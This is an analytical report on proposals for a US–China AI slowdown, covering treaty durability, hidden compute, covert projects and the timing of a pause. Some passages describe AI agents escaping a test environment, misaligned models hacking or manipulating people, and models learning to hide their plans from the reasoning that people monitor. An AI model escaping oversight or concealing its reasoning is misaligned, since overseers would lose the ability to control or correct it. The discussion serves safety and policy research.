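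Governments can leave or suspend an agreement even when its inspections are working. When the US left the Iran deal in 2018, international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its main nuclear commitments. Russia suspended New START during its war in Ukraine, and it did not do so because inspectors had caught the US hiding missiles. Both cases support Friedman's argument that verification does not create political will.

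Governments have also kept agreements with weak inspections, or none. In a database of 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40 percent of the regulated weapons had no oversight. Some treaties survive cheating. The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, yet the treaty lasted 30 years. The violation did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. An AI deal could tolerate less cheating, because a country that secretly built superintelligence might immediately gain such an advantage (see section 9).

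New START was also simpler to maintain because its limits stayed the same. Each country could deploy 1,550 nuclear warheads in both 2018 and 2025. Under Plan A, governments would raise the capability ceiling repeatedly for about five years, and they would have to agree each time on what was safe. If they raised it twice a year, they would need ten agreements. If they had a 95 percent chance of reaching each one, they would have about a 60 percent chance of reaching all ten.

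The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longest, but it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while almost everyone else promised not to build any. The strongest countries therefore had good reason to defend it. The Quincy Institute says cooperation between the superpowers supported non-proliferation for decades but has faltered in recent years. Plan A requires more of the leading country, which would have to let its rivals catch up.

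China's commitment could weaken as well as America's. China's main reason to sign is that it is losing the race, but Plan A would help it catch up, so the plan's success could remove that reason. The danger of misaligned AI would then have to be enough to keep China in the agreement.

Kokotajlo thinks the danger from AI is a stronger motive for keeping to an agreement than any nuclear treaty had. In the version of his interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he points out that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owners, while AI might. A president also cannot easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but could use superintelligence to do so. Many people in each country would therefore have reasons to support an AI agreement even if they cared little about foreign policy.

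His preferred comparison is the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted one another worked together every day. It shows that enemies can cooperate closely against a shared threat. But the alliance lasted only about four years, and relations soured soon after the allies won. An AI slowdown could break down in the same way if alignment research went well. In one scenario Kokotajlo describes, researchers make real progress, American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely, and a new president lets them try while other governments are still unconvinced.

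### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments were still far from such an agreement in late 2026. The hotline the White House was working towards in November (section 4) would not require either country to slow down.

In March, Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-policy institute, judged international coordination on AI "close to impossible" under current conditions. It argued that the US and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that better summits would not change this. It thought rapid progress might come only after a crisis had made inaction too dangerous, and wanted governments to prepare for that moment. Governments could sign a deal quickly after a crisis, but the fear that led them to sign might fade long before ten years were up.

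The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China would sign a slowdown agreement and then cheat. It thinks China knows it is behind and would benefit from speeding up while everyone else slowed down. It compares this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet behaviour in the Cold War. AI 2040 also assumes China is behind, but concludes China would accept a real slowdown to avoid losing. Which view is right depends partly on whether Chinese leaders fear AI itself and partly on whether they think they could cheat without the US noticing.

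Recent nuclear diplomacy is not encouraging. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and President Trump declined a Russian proposal to keep observing its limits. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) describes bringing China into future nuclear talks as a priority for the administration. Any AI negotiations would therefore be between governments with no current limits on their nuclear arsenals either.

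Kokotajlo now thinks his team should have shown the US regulating its own companies before approaching China. He told Lawfare that China would be more likely to agree after seeing that America had already acted. This order could also make a collapse of the international deal less dangerous, because American companies would still have to obey the US law unless Congress repealed it.

### Stockpiled compute after a collapse

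If a deal collapsed, the two countries could race faster than before, because Plan A lets them keep building chips while it limits what developers do with them. Kokotajlo gives the example of developers who are a year from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. By 2033, they might have enough extra compute to build it in about a month.

The table uses two figures from section 5: compute grows about fivefold a year, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. It assumes that this growth begins at the start of the deal, and that the AI systems themselves do not improve until the deal ends:

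| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with the start | Length of the renewed race | Total delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1 times | 12 months | None |
| After 1 year | 5 times | 4 months | 4 months |
| After 2 years | 25 times | 5 to 6 weeks | 13 months |
| After 3 years | 125 times | 12 days | 2 years |

A three-year deal therefore delays superintelligence by only two years. It also shrinks the final race from a year to 12 days, which leaves almost no time to study the most dangerous systems or negotiate a new agreement. In Plan A, the AI systems would also improve during those three years, so the race could be even shorter.

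One reviewer of the plan doubts that a faster race would be so much worse. He thinks the risk depends more on how well people understand alignment when the race begins, and that this understanding would have grown during the deal. He also argues that developers would not have to go as fast as their chips allowed. Both points are reasonable, but governments that had just stopped trusting each other would be under great pressure to use every chip they had.

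### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A proposes destroying the new chips if the deal fails, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the US. If the deal collapsed, each country could move to seize the other's data centres, and the staff would destroy the chips rather than let a rival have them. Both countries would then have roughly the compute they had before the deal.

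The location is meant to limit the fighting. China could destroy an American data centre in Virginia only by attacking American soil, which might start a world war. If the centre were in a distant neutral country, the US might manage to defend it, or China might not bother to attack. The US could not expect to hold a centre in Mongolia, so the American staff there would have little reason to do anything except wreck the chips and leave.

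Kokotajlo would also like each country to have a kill switch for the other's chips. Chips in American data centres would need a regular code from China to keep working, and those in Chinese data centres would need one from the US. Using the switch would avoid any fighting, but a government might worry that its rival had found a way around it. He would therefore use both methods.

Neither method works unless a government is willing to use it. Davidson points out that nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate, while a country that destroyed its rival's compute would expect to lose its own in return, so it might prefer to let the rival cheat. Kokotajlo wants destroying compute to harm the attacker too, so that nobody threatens it over something like a tariff, and he thinks governments would still destroy a rival's compute if they were frightened enough.

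If losing its new compute would be a tenth as bad for a country as a disaster caused by its rival's superintelligence, the country should act when it thinks the chance of that disaster is above 10 percent. According to Hamamoto, AI and robots do about 20 percent of all labour by value in the scenario in 2032, and about 85 percent in 2035. If the harm from losing the compute rose in proportion to that share, the threshold would rise to more than 40 percent, and the threat to act would be less believable when the stockpile was most dangerous.

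Friedman worries that a government might act too soon. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some weapons would survive a surprise attack, so nobody has to fire first. Data centres in Mongolia could not survive one, so in a crisis or a false alarm, a government might attack or sabotage its rival's centres for fear of losing its own. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with interests of their own.

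Kokotajlo replies that the two countries are only examples, and that others might welcome the money and influence. But hosts would gain the power to destroy the data centres, so governments would have to negotiate over who could destroy what. He thinks these talks could plausibly fail. Davidson's alternative of freezing chip production would avoid the problem, because a collapse would leave no new stockpile to destroy.

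### Whether better AI could hold a deal together

Lifland guesses that Plan A would be more durable than a complete shutdown, because more capable AI could help stabilise the agreement. He is not confident, since faster progress could also destabilise it. AI 2040 imagines reliable lie detectors for people and AI systems in the late 2030s. A leader who refused to be tested would then look suspicious. Alexander hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters would help voters and politicians foresee the likely results of a policy, such as restarting the race.

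A large economic boom could help too, because people who received a generous yearly payment from AI would have something to lose if the deal collapsed. Some supporters of a shutdown disagree. They think a simple ban on training stronger AI is easier to defend, and that a deal becomes weaker once governments allow such training.

Timing is a more serious problem for Lifland's hope. On his figures, almost four-fifths of the ten-year risk of decline comes in the first five years, before AI reaches expert level in the scenario, so governments would face most of the risk without the technologies that were supposed to help. Friedman's suggestions are less ambitious but available from the start: neutral bodies to settle disputes, a notice period before any country can withdraw, and national laws that survive a change of leader.

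## How long until secret projects and cheaper AI undo a slowdown

A slowdown can fail even if no government leaves it. A covert project could breach the agreement by using hidden chips to keep working on forbidden AI, and better methods would steadily reduce the number of chips it needed. How long it would take to undo the slowdown depends mainly on how much compute the project can hide, how much it learns from everyone else, and how close AI was to superintelligence when the project began.

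### How much compute a country could hide

The AI 2040 team estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander treats the other 1.5 percent as the most a cheating country could use, and reports the team's calculation that such a country would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The team also estimates the share of the world's AI compute that a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the deal and gave the US no unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is 0.5 percent, with an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent.

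The 1.5 percent covers every chip that governments fail to trace, while the 0.5 percent covers only what a single project could gather. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), so the two figures are 3 million and 1 million. Alexander also applies the 98.5 percent tracing rate to China's own chips, which is a different claim. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, diverting 0.5 percent of world compute would mean hiding 5 percent of its own, more than three times the 1.5 percent he allows for.

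Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much hardware a secret project might obtain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, thinks the diverted chips it found in public records almost certainly understate the true volume. Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from anyone inside China, so a treaty with inspectors would be much harder to evade. But Plan A's inspectors would trace many smaller clusters through sales records, and smugglers have already falsified or bypassed a lot of these records.

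Public information would not help inspectors much either. In early 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 10 to 20 percent of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and only about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Governments could demand company records and send inspectors, but they would have to find almost everything that outside researchers had missed.

Large sites are the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. If a state does try, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Hiding 500,000 would therefore take at least five sites, each at the top of that range. The sea floor is another proposed hiding place, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear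 whether underwater centres could be large enough to train leading models.

Electricity use will become a weaker clue to secret projects. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the largest naval reactors can supply. Computing power per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and at that rate the same compute would need only about 12 megawatts after five years. One 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at about 500, so a site of that size would not stand out.

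Spies and whistleblowers could expose secret projects that satellites miss, since a large project needs hundreds of people to keep quiet for years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance with research bans, including some aimed at covert projects.

The search also gets harder as the legal stock of chips grows. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors must account for 99.75 percent of 200 million. After the hundredfold growth in AI 2040's scenario, they would have to account for 99.9975 percent of 20 billion.

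### Why one year of work might take more than ten

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, developers are only about a year from superintelligence when the deal takes effect, and afterwards they have to publish nearly all their methods. Yet a Chinese covert project seemed to reach top-expert level in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. A reader of the launch post was baffled that it would need more than ten years to do one year's work.

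The team answered that the covert project would have far too few chips. In the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Before the deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, so the covert project is trying to finish that work with 1/200 of the compute.

According to the rule in section 5, ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the rule also works in reverse, a project with a tenth of the compute takes about five times as long. The table applies this to projects that start from either of two points and learn nothing from outside. The later starting point is expert-level AI, which is about two months from superintelligence in the group's scenario without a deal.

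| Hidden compute (H100-equivalents) | Shortfall | Time needed from one year away | Time needed from two months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 times | 41 years | 7 years |
| 1 million | 100 times | 25 years | 4 years |
| 3 million | 33 times | 12 years | 2 years |

The rule is an extrapolation, but it makes the team's answer plausible. With a 200-fold shortfall, taking ten years to do one year's work is not slow. The scenario's project finishes about 15 years after the deal instead of 41, and published methods probably explain much of the difference.

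When the deal begins matters as much as the chips. One of the plan's authors thinks covert projects look manageable if it begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and more manageable if it begins earlier, but much more worrying if it begins well into an intelligence explosion. The group's November forecasts imply that a late start is more likely.

A project could also catch up in one step by stealing a model. Under Plan A, the licensed companies reach expert level in about 2035. By the table's rule, a project that stole an expert-level model then and had 3 million H100-equivalents could reach superintelligence in about 2037, halfway through the pause. With 500,000, it could do so in about 2042.

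Another reader pointed out, however, that AI chips may mostly fail after about five years of use. A secret project that could not replace its chips would have to run them less or finish early. The longer it ran, the more likely it would be that someone would talk or an intelligence agency would notice. The team thinks a project of this size would very likely be caught. It also expects that by 2040 lie detectors and better inspections would make governments confident that no such project existed.

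One of AI 2040's authors estimates a risk of about 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the deal in its first ten years, or gets close enough to force the other side to respond. Even if such a project would typically take more than a decade, it could move faster by hiding more chips than expected, stealing a model or discovering a better method. The estimate also allows for the chance that neither country tries. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost many industries and are not aiming for general human-level AI. They might change their minds if they came to share American fears about falling behind.

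A colleague puts the risk that the deal collapses or decays at about 50 percent (section 8). The person who made the 20 percent estimate considers a covert project's victory only slightly worse than that collapse or decay. If the two risks were independent, the deal would have about a 40 percent chance of avoiding both for ten years.

### What a covert project can learn from everyone else

The author also estimated how much of the licensed companies' progress a covert project could use under each of the three secrecy arrangements from section 6:

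| Arrangement | Progress in methods and data that leaks | Model weights kept safe | Total progress a covert project can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% |

The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data, and half from training with more compute. A covert project can copy leaked methods, but it can benefit from someone else's training compute only by stealing the trained model. Under total research transparency, it gets 67 percent of the progress from methods and data and 10 percent of the progress from compute, or 38 percent of the total.

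The author labels the 67, 47 and 14 percent as the shares "defended", but the totals make sense only if they are the shares leaked. Otherwise, the covert project would get a larger share of all progress when companies published almost nothing (about 43 percent) than when they published everything (about 22 percent).

If the licensed companies made ten years' worth of progress, the covert project would gain almost four years' worth through leaks under total research transparency, and about eight months' worth under algorithmic security. Plan A tries to reduce the leak by relying mainly on chips for progress. If methods and data supplied only a tenth of the progress, the leak under total research transparency would fall from 38 to 16 percent. Stolen models would then account for more than half of the leak, so guarding the weights would reduce it more than hiding the methods would.

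These percentages assume steady progress, but a single discovery could matter more than years of small improvements. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project describes a breakthrough that lets AI keep learning on the job as "a huge gift" to any covert project. A new model design or training algorithm can fit in a short paper, so it spreads more easily than a huge library of training exercises or a method that works only on particular chips or at very large scale. Regulators could push companies towards the kinds of progress that are hard to copy.

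One critic thinks researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that publishing it would be fatal. The critic wants governments to punish people for spreading advanced AI research, as the US does for details of nuclear weapons and military radar. An AI 2040 author replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter objected that if officials from both superpowers knew the method, each government could use it in secret. Those two governments are also the best able to hide large numbers of chips, so secrecy would do least to stop the most dangerous violators.

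### How quickly the compute requirement falls

The table of hidden compute assumed that the project's methods stayed the same. Suppose instead that 100 million H100-equivalents could produce superintelligence in a year when the deal begins, and that better methods divide the requirement by *r* each year. After *t* years, the same job needs only 100 million/*r*^*t*. The next table gives the time until a hidden stock of chips could do it in a year, if the covert project gets every new method:

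| Hidden compute (H100-equivalents) | Methods improve 1.6 times a year | Methods improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 7 years | 3 years |
| 500,000 | 11 years | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 15 years | 6 years |
| 16 | 33 years | 14 years |

At the faster rate of 3, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents finishes about halfway through a ten-year slowdown, while at the slower rate of 1.6 it finishes after the slowdown has ended. Reducing the rate from 3 to 1.6 delays the project by more than six years, even if no hidden chips are found. Cutting the hidden stock from 500,000 to 100,000 delays it by only about three and a half years at the slower rate and a year and a half at the faster one.

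The last row shows the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would allow outside monitored sites. It is sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat fewer than it took to train some well-known models in 2025. If methods improved threefold each year, then after five years a run at that limit would match one that had originally required 243 times as many calculations. The draft therefore restricts research on AI methods as well as the size of training runs.

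It also estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the US and China without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up.

Cheaper chips add to the problem wherever people can buy them, but they don't help a covert project that is limited to the chips it already has. For those who can buy new chips, if methods and computing power per dollar each improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, the cost of building a given AI falls about a hundredfold in five years. One reader calculated that a system costing $1 billion at the start of a five-year pause might cost $10 million at the end, or $1 million if progress was faster.

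Alexander thinks any deal between distrustful rivals would eventually become impossible, because once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, anyone might be hiding a few such machines. Governments could delay that point with little sacrifice, but preventing it might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

### Evidence from 2026

Recent evidence about the rate of AI progress comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how well the models predicted code from OpenAI's own codebase before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

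Developers can also lower the loss by using more chips, so the compute requirement is not necessarily falling seven times as fast. But a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the table's faster column is more realistic than the slower one, at least while companies are still racing.

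*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less alarming explanation for the sudden drop in loss. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It solved the problem in early 2026, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used the chips it had accumulated. The drop would then be a one-off. Even so, averaged over the nine months of fast progress and the two slow years before them, the loss fell about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend.

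If gw is right, the episode is also a small example of an overhang, in which two years of stored-up research and chips took effect within about six months. A slowdown that held back training but let researchers keep working could end the same way.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture some of the progress that a slowdown would need to control. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by models trained to reason through problems.

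OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use loss to set shared limits, and not pass each one until they can monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but warns that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. As Lorica recounts, companies held at a given loss would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better training methods. A limit on loss would therefore erode much as a limit on compute does.

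China is a test of how much a shortage of chips slows AI developers. Anthropic, which supports restricting chip exports to China, says that the US and other democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. The best Chinese models with downloadable weights are only some months behind the best American ones.

The gap in compute has therefore not left Chinese models many years behind American ones. But this is weak evidence about covert projects, which would face a compute gap of 100 or 200 times. Chinese companies can also hire openly, sell their products and learn from American models. A covert project could do little of this, although Plan A would publish the methods the project needed.

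### Fewer chips instead of fewer ideas

Governments could address hidden compute and falling compute requirements by restricting the supply of chips more severely than Plan A does. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce AI 2040, proposed letting research on methods continue but with very few chips. The staff member thinks that strict limits on compute supply would, on their own, gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

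The claim depends on how much a chip shortage would slow research. If developers had 1/200 of the compute they needed, the shortage would last 15 years only if methods improved by no more than about 42 percent a year, and 30 years only if they improved by no more than about 19 percent a year. Both rates are well below the table's slower rate of 60 percent. They might be realistic if researchers could not run large experiments, since one commenter estimates that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on scale.

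Another difficulty is that limiting the supply of chips slows AI only if chips are scarce, so it works best when it starts years before the danger. If AI is a year from superintelligence when the limits begin, developers will already own enough chips to build it. Stopping chip production would not hold them back, so governments would have to remove or lock up most existing chips, or ban their use for training.

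A reader of the launch post suggested that the US, its allies and China go much further and destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. They would also destroy the equipment for building those machines and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The reader thinks that if the agreement then collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models again, which would leave time to negotiate another deal.

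China's attempt to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machine suggests that this is not far-fetched. According to press reports cited by another reader, a team of former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, completed a prototype in 2025, about six years into China's effort. It had not yet produced a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. If China meets that target, the effort will have taken about nine years, even with experienced engineers and parts from an existing industry. But a secret attempt to rebuild could start before the agreement collapsed, and people who remember how to make the machines are harder to monitor than the machines.

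The reader's main argument for dismantling is that governments are better at controlling objects than ideas. Officials can tell whether a factory is running. Under Plan A, they would have to notice that a new training method made AI more capable, persuade other countries to ban it, and do both before their own companies copied it. The reader doubts that this would slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two.

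An AI 2040 author replied that dismantling the AI industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make small covert projects more dangerous. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would be tiny beside the legal AI industry under Plan A, but might be the most advanced anywhere if that industry didn't exist. By 2040, it might have improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research.

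The reader was less worried, because a world frightened enough to destroy its own chip factories would probably bomb a secret data centre if it found one. The reader put the chance that spies would find it at over 70 percent. A hidden superintelligence would also have few chips and robots to take over, whereas in Plan A it could try to seize part of an enormous robot economy.

Chip failures would help such a ban, but only if methods improved slowly. If a fifth of the chips wore out each year and nobody replaced them, about a tenth would be left after ten years. If methods improved by 25 percent a year, the gain would exactly cancel the loss. If they improved by 60 percent a year, the surviving tenth could do about 12 times as much after ten years as the full stock could at the start.

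One commenter objected that Plan S, as AI 2040 describes it, would let chip research continue, and that several more decades of chip improvements could make the eventual race much faster than if nobody had paused. The commenter would ban research into more efficient chips and reduce the number of chip factories, so that anyone who left the deal would take as long as possible to start again. The AI 2040 author has modelled both AI progress and hidden chips, and does not think it is obvious whether dismantling or Plan A would last longer.

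## The objection that a pause near human level is too late and too short

Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts before governments halt its progress. Some people who want a slowdown at least as much as Plan A's authors do think this is the wrong point to stop. They expect expert-level AI to be too dangerous and too tempting to keep at that level, and they doubt that five years there would be enough to solve alignment. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, and Katja Grace, in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, want governments to stop AI development as soon as they can. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt that could last for decades.

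### Whether people can control expert-level AI

Plan A relies on people keeping control of expert-level AI for years before they know whether it is aligned. The Hugging Face break-in is the critics' best evidence that this could fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment even though they had not reached expert level.

Alexander's answer, in *Introducing Plan A*, is to have people, and AI systems playing the part of a misaligned AI, constantly attack the data centres' security. Researchers would also deliberately create some misaligned models, under tight restrictions, and measure their ability to hack and to manipulate people. Governments would then make sure that a model with those skills could not escape. OpenAI already does a little of this by having its strongest models test the barriers around its training systems.

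One critic replies that the precautions have to work at dozens of companies, every time, for years. Suppose 20 companies run expert-level AI for five years, or 100 company-years. If each company has a 1 percent chance of a serious escape in any year, the chance of at least one escape over the whole period is 63 percent. If the companies reduce the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the overall chance is still about 10 percent. The critic expects careless mistakes, such as training a model against its own written reasoning, which can teach the model to keep its plans out of the text that people monitor.

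An escaped expert-level system would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, because it would still need chips to run on, and inspectors would be watching nearly all of them. AI 2040 also proposes deals that would give misaligned systems something they wanted in return for cooperating. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, supports trying this but doubts that the AI systems of 2035 would keep their promises, or have enough continuity for a promise to mean anything. In the scenario, lie detectors for AI become reliable only in 2037, two years after AI reaches expert level.

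People disagree about this premise more than any other. One commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* compares expert-level AI to a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and thinks no amount of regulation would contain them. An AI 2040 author thinks people could plausibly control even moderately superhuman AI, at least in some areas, but isn't confident. If control didn't work, the author would instead wait for technologies that raise human intelligence.

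### Stopping at the most profitable moment

Dickens thinks a pause gets harder to agree on as AI gets more useful. Once AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people, a company that stops improving it gives up far more money than it would today, so its lobbyists will fight a pause harder. Armed forces will also see more clearly what they would lose by pausing.

A company faces an especially bad choice if it would have to pause alone. It would certainly lose profits by stopping, and a rival might build superintelligence anyway, whereas continuing might not lead to disaster. Dickens doubts that anyone under that much pressure would judge the risk fairly.

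An agreement would remove some of the pressure. Under Plan A, companies could keep selling expert-level AI during the pause, and no competitor could release anything stronger. Each would give up only the extra profit from further improvements. Dickens acknowledges that public opinion could help too. AI is already unpopular, and demands for a pause from people who lose their jobs to it may outweigh the industry's opposition.

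Expert-level AI might also transform society before the pause began. Dickens thinks it is risky to rely on a plan whose main step comes after unpredictable changes. A commenter on Grace's post adds that campaigners will struggle to win support for a pause once AI can flood the internet with persuasive articles against it.

AI 2040 instead expresses hope that AI forecasters and advisers would help voters and officials make wiser decisions. One critic doubts that this requires stronger AI. Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write for one another's posts, needed no language models. If better tools for public debate mostly require people to build them, not stronger AI, governments could halt AI development first and build the tools during the halt.

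### Secret research once AI does the work

AI that can speed up alignment research can also speed up capabilities research. Dickens expects it to be better at capabilities research, because gains in capability are easier to measure. The experiments in section 7 support this, since AI systems doing research did best when they had a score to raise. Inspectors are also less likely to catch a project if one person with access to the latest model can do what once took a team of PhDs.

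The AI 2040 team replies that a covert project would still be short of chips. It estimates that even a competent one would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. The team gives such a project around a 10 percent chance of reaching expert level undetected before 2040. That figure is for a project that has to build its own AI, and one that stole an expert-level model would move much faster (section 9).

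MIRI's draft agreement raises a more basic problem, which is that a pause is harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists. Before then, governments only have to stop people from training one. Afterward, they also have to control everyone who runs a model that can do AI research, which takes far more intrusive inspections. Plan A accepts the need for these inspections.

### The time it takes to stop

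Researchers have no reliable way to predict when AI will become dangerous, which is why the MIRI draft sets its limits low. Grace points out that governments could not stop AI development immediately even if they knew where the danger began. AI would keep improving while they argued, and by the time everyone was sure that the latest models were dangerous, it would be very late to start building the means to stop.

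One commenter on Grace's post described how slowly a pause could come about. Campaigners have to win over policymakers and the public, and experts have to work out the details. The first round of talks will probably fail, and when governments do agree, they will probably set a starting date two years away. If talks began in January 2027 and took only a year, the pause would start in January 2030. The AI Futures Project expects AI able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. Dickens concedes that a pause "as soon as possible" may turn out to be a pause at human level, so the two camps would be asking for much the same thing.

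Another commenter thought a frightened government could move much faster. The US had just placed controls on Anthropic's Fable model, and he or she thought the government could achieve most of a domestic pause by telling the big American companies to stop and settling the details later. Others objected that controls on releasing a model do little good while its developer keeps working on the next one. Such controls may even do harm, because outside researchers see less of what the developer has built.

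Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about AI should agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and on becoming much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen. Mowshowitz likes this in theory, but in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* he doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because developers have rushed past many warning signs that people once considered obvious red lines.

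Grace also wants to start early because she expects a first pause to make later ones easier, since people would have built the machinery and seen that stopping was possible. Her readers argued about whether Covid was a counterexample. Governments learned a lot from the pandemic, including how to produce vaccines quickly, but opponents of lockdowns also had time to organise. A pause in AI development would disrupt most people's lives much less than a lockdown did. Even so, one reader gave about 50-50 odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely, because a pause that let China catch up, or that seemed to have achieved nothing, could discredit the idea.

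### Why five years might not be enough

MIRI's researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but might still not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is or how to be confident in a solution. They would rather prepare for a long halt, which leaders can shorten if the problem turns out to be easy.

Plan A's five years are only a forecast, however, and governments are supposed to wait longer if alignment needs it. One AI 2040 author agrees that the world might need decades but objects to planning as though it certainly will. If alignment can be solved sooner, the author thinks having stronger AI to help researchers could matter a lot. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long governments would actually wait. After five years at expert level, alignment might still be unsolved, while the economy depended on AI and companies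 were asking to develop it further.

MIRI's researchers also doubt that AI labour would shorten the wait. The first human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly, and systems strong enough to do so may be too dangerous to build. Kokotajlo's "sweet spot" exists only if some level of AI capability avoids both problems.

Another critic thinks alignment depends on exceptional insights, and that AI systems are improving at skills whose absence never limited its progress. This became harder to believe in 2026, when AI found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations. But a program could check those proofs, and the critic may still be right about the part of alignment where no program can check the work (section 7).

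*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes a comment by Nate Soares of MIRI, who predicts that people working on alignment with AI systems will converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people who have come so far will listen. If he is right, the pause would end too early, however long governments had planned for it to last.

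Other problems besides alignment also need time. Governments would have to deal with mass unemployment, the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, and the concentration of power. MIRI's researchers warn that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Expert-level AI would be enough to cause some of these problems, since it could replace most workers and help a leader seize power. An early halt would give governments time to prepare, whereas under Plan A they would have to prepare while AI capabilities were still rising.

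The longest proposed halts would last until more intelligent people could do the research. Several supporters think raising adults' intelligence will be much harder than choosing or editing the genes of embryos. One thinks genetic methods are quite likely to work within the next couple of decades, and another thinks they are very likely to raise intelligence by two standard deviations, or about 30 IQ points. If the methods took 20 years to develop and the children took another 25 to become researchers, the halt would have to last 45 years. An agreement with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 64 percent chance of lasting that long, but at 4 percent a year the chance falls to 16 percent.

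### What the MIRI agreement stops and allows

The United States and China would lead the coalition in MIRI's draft and would be the first members of the council that governs it. Its main rule depends on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Officials must approve and monitor the training |
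| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

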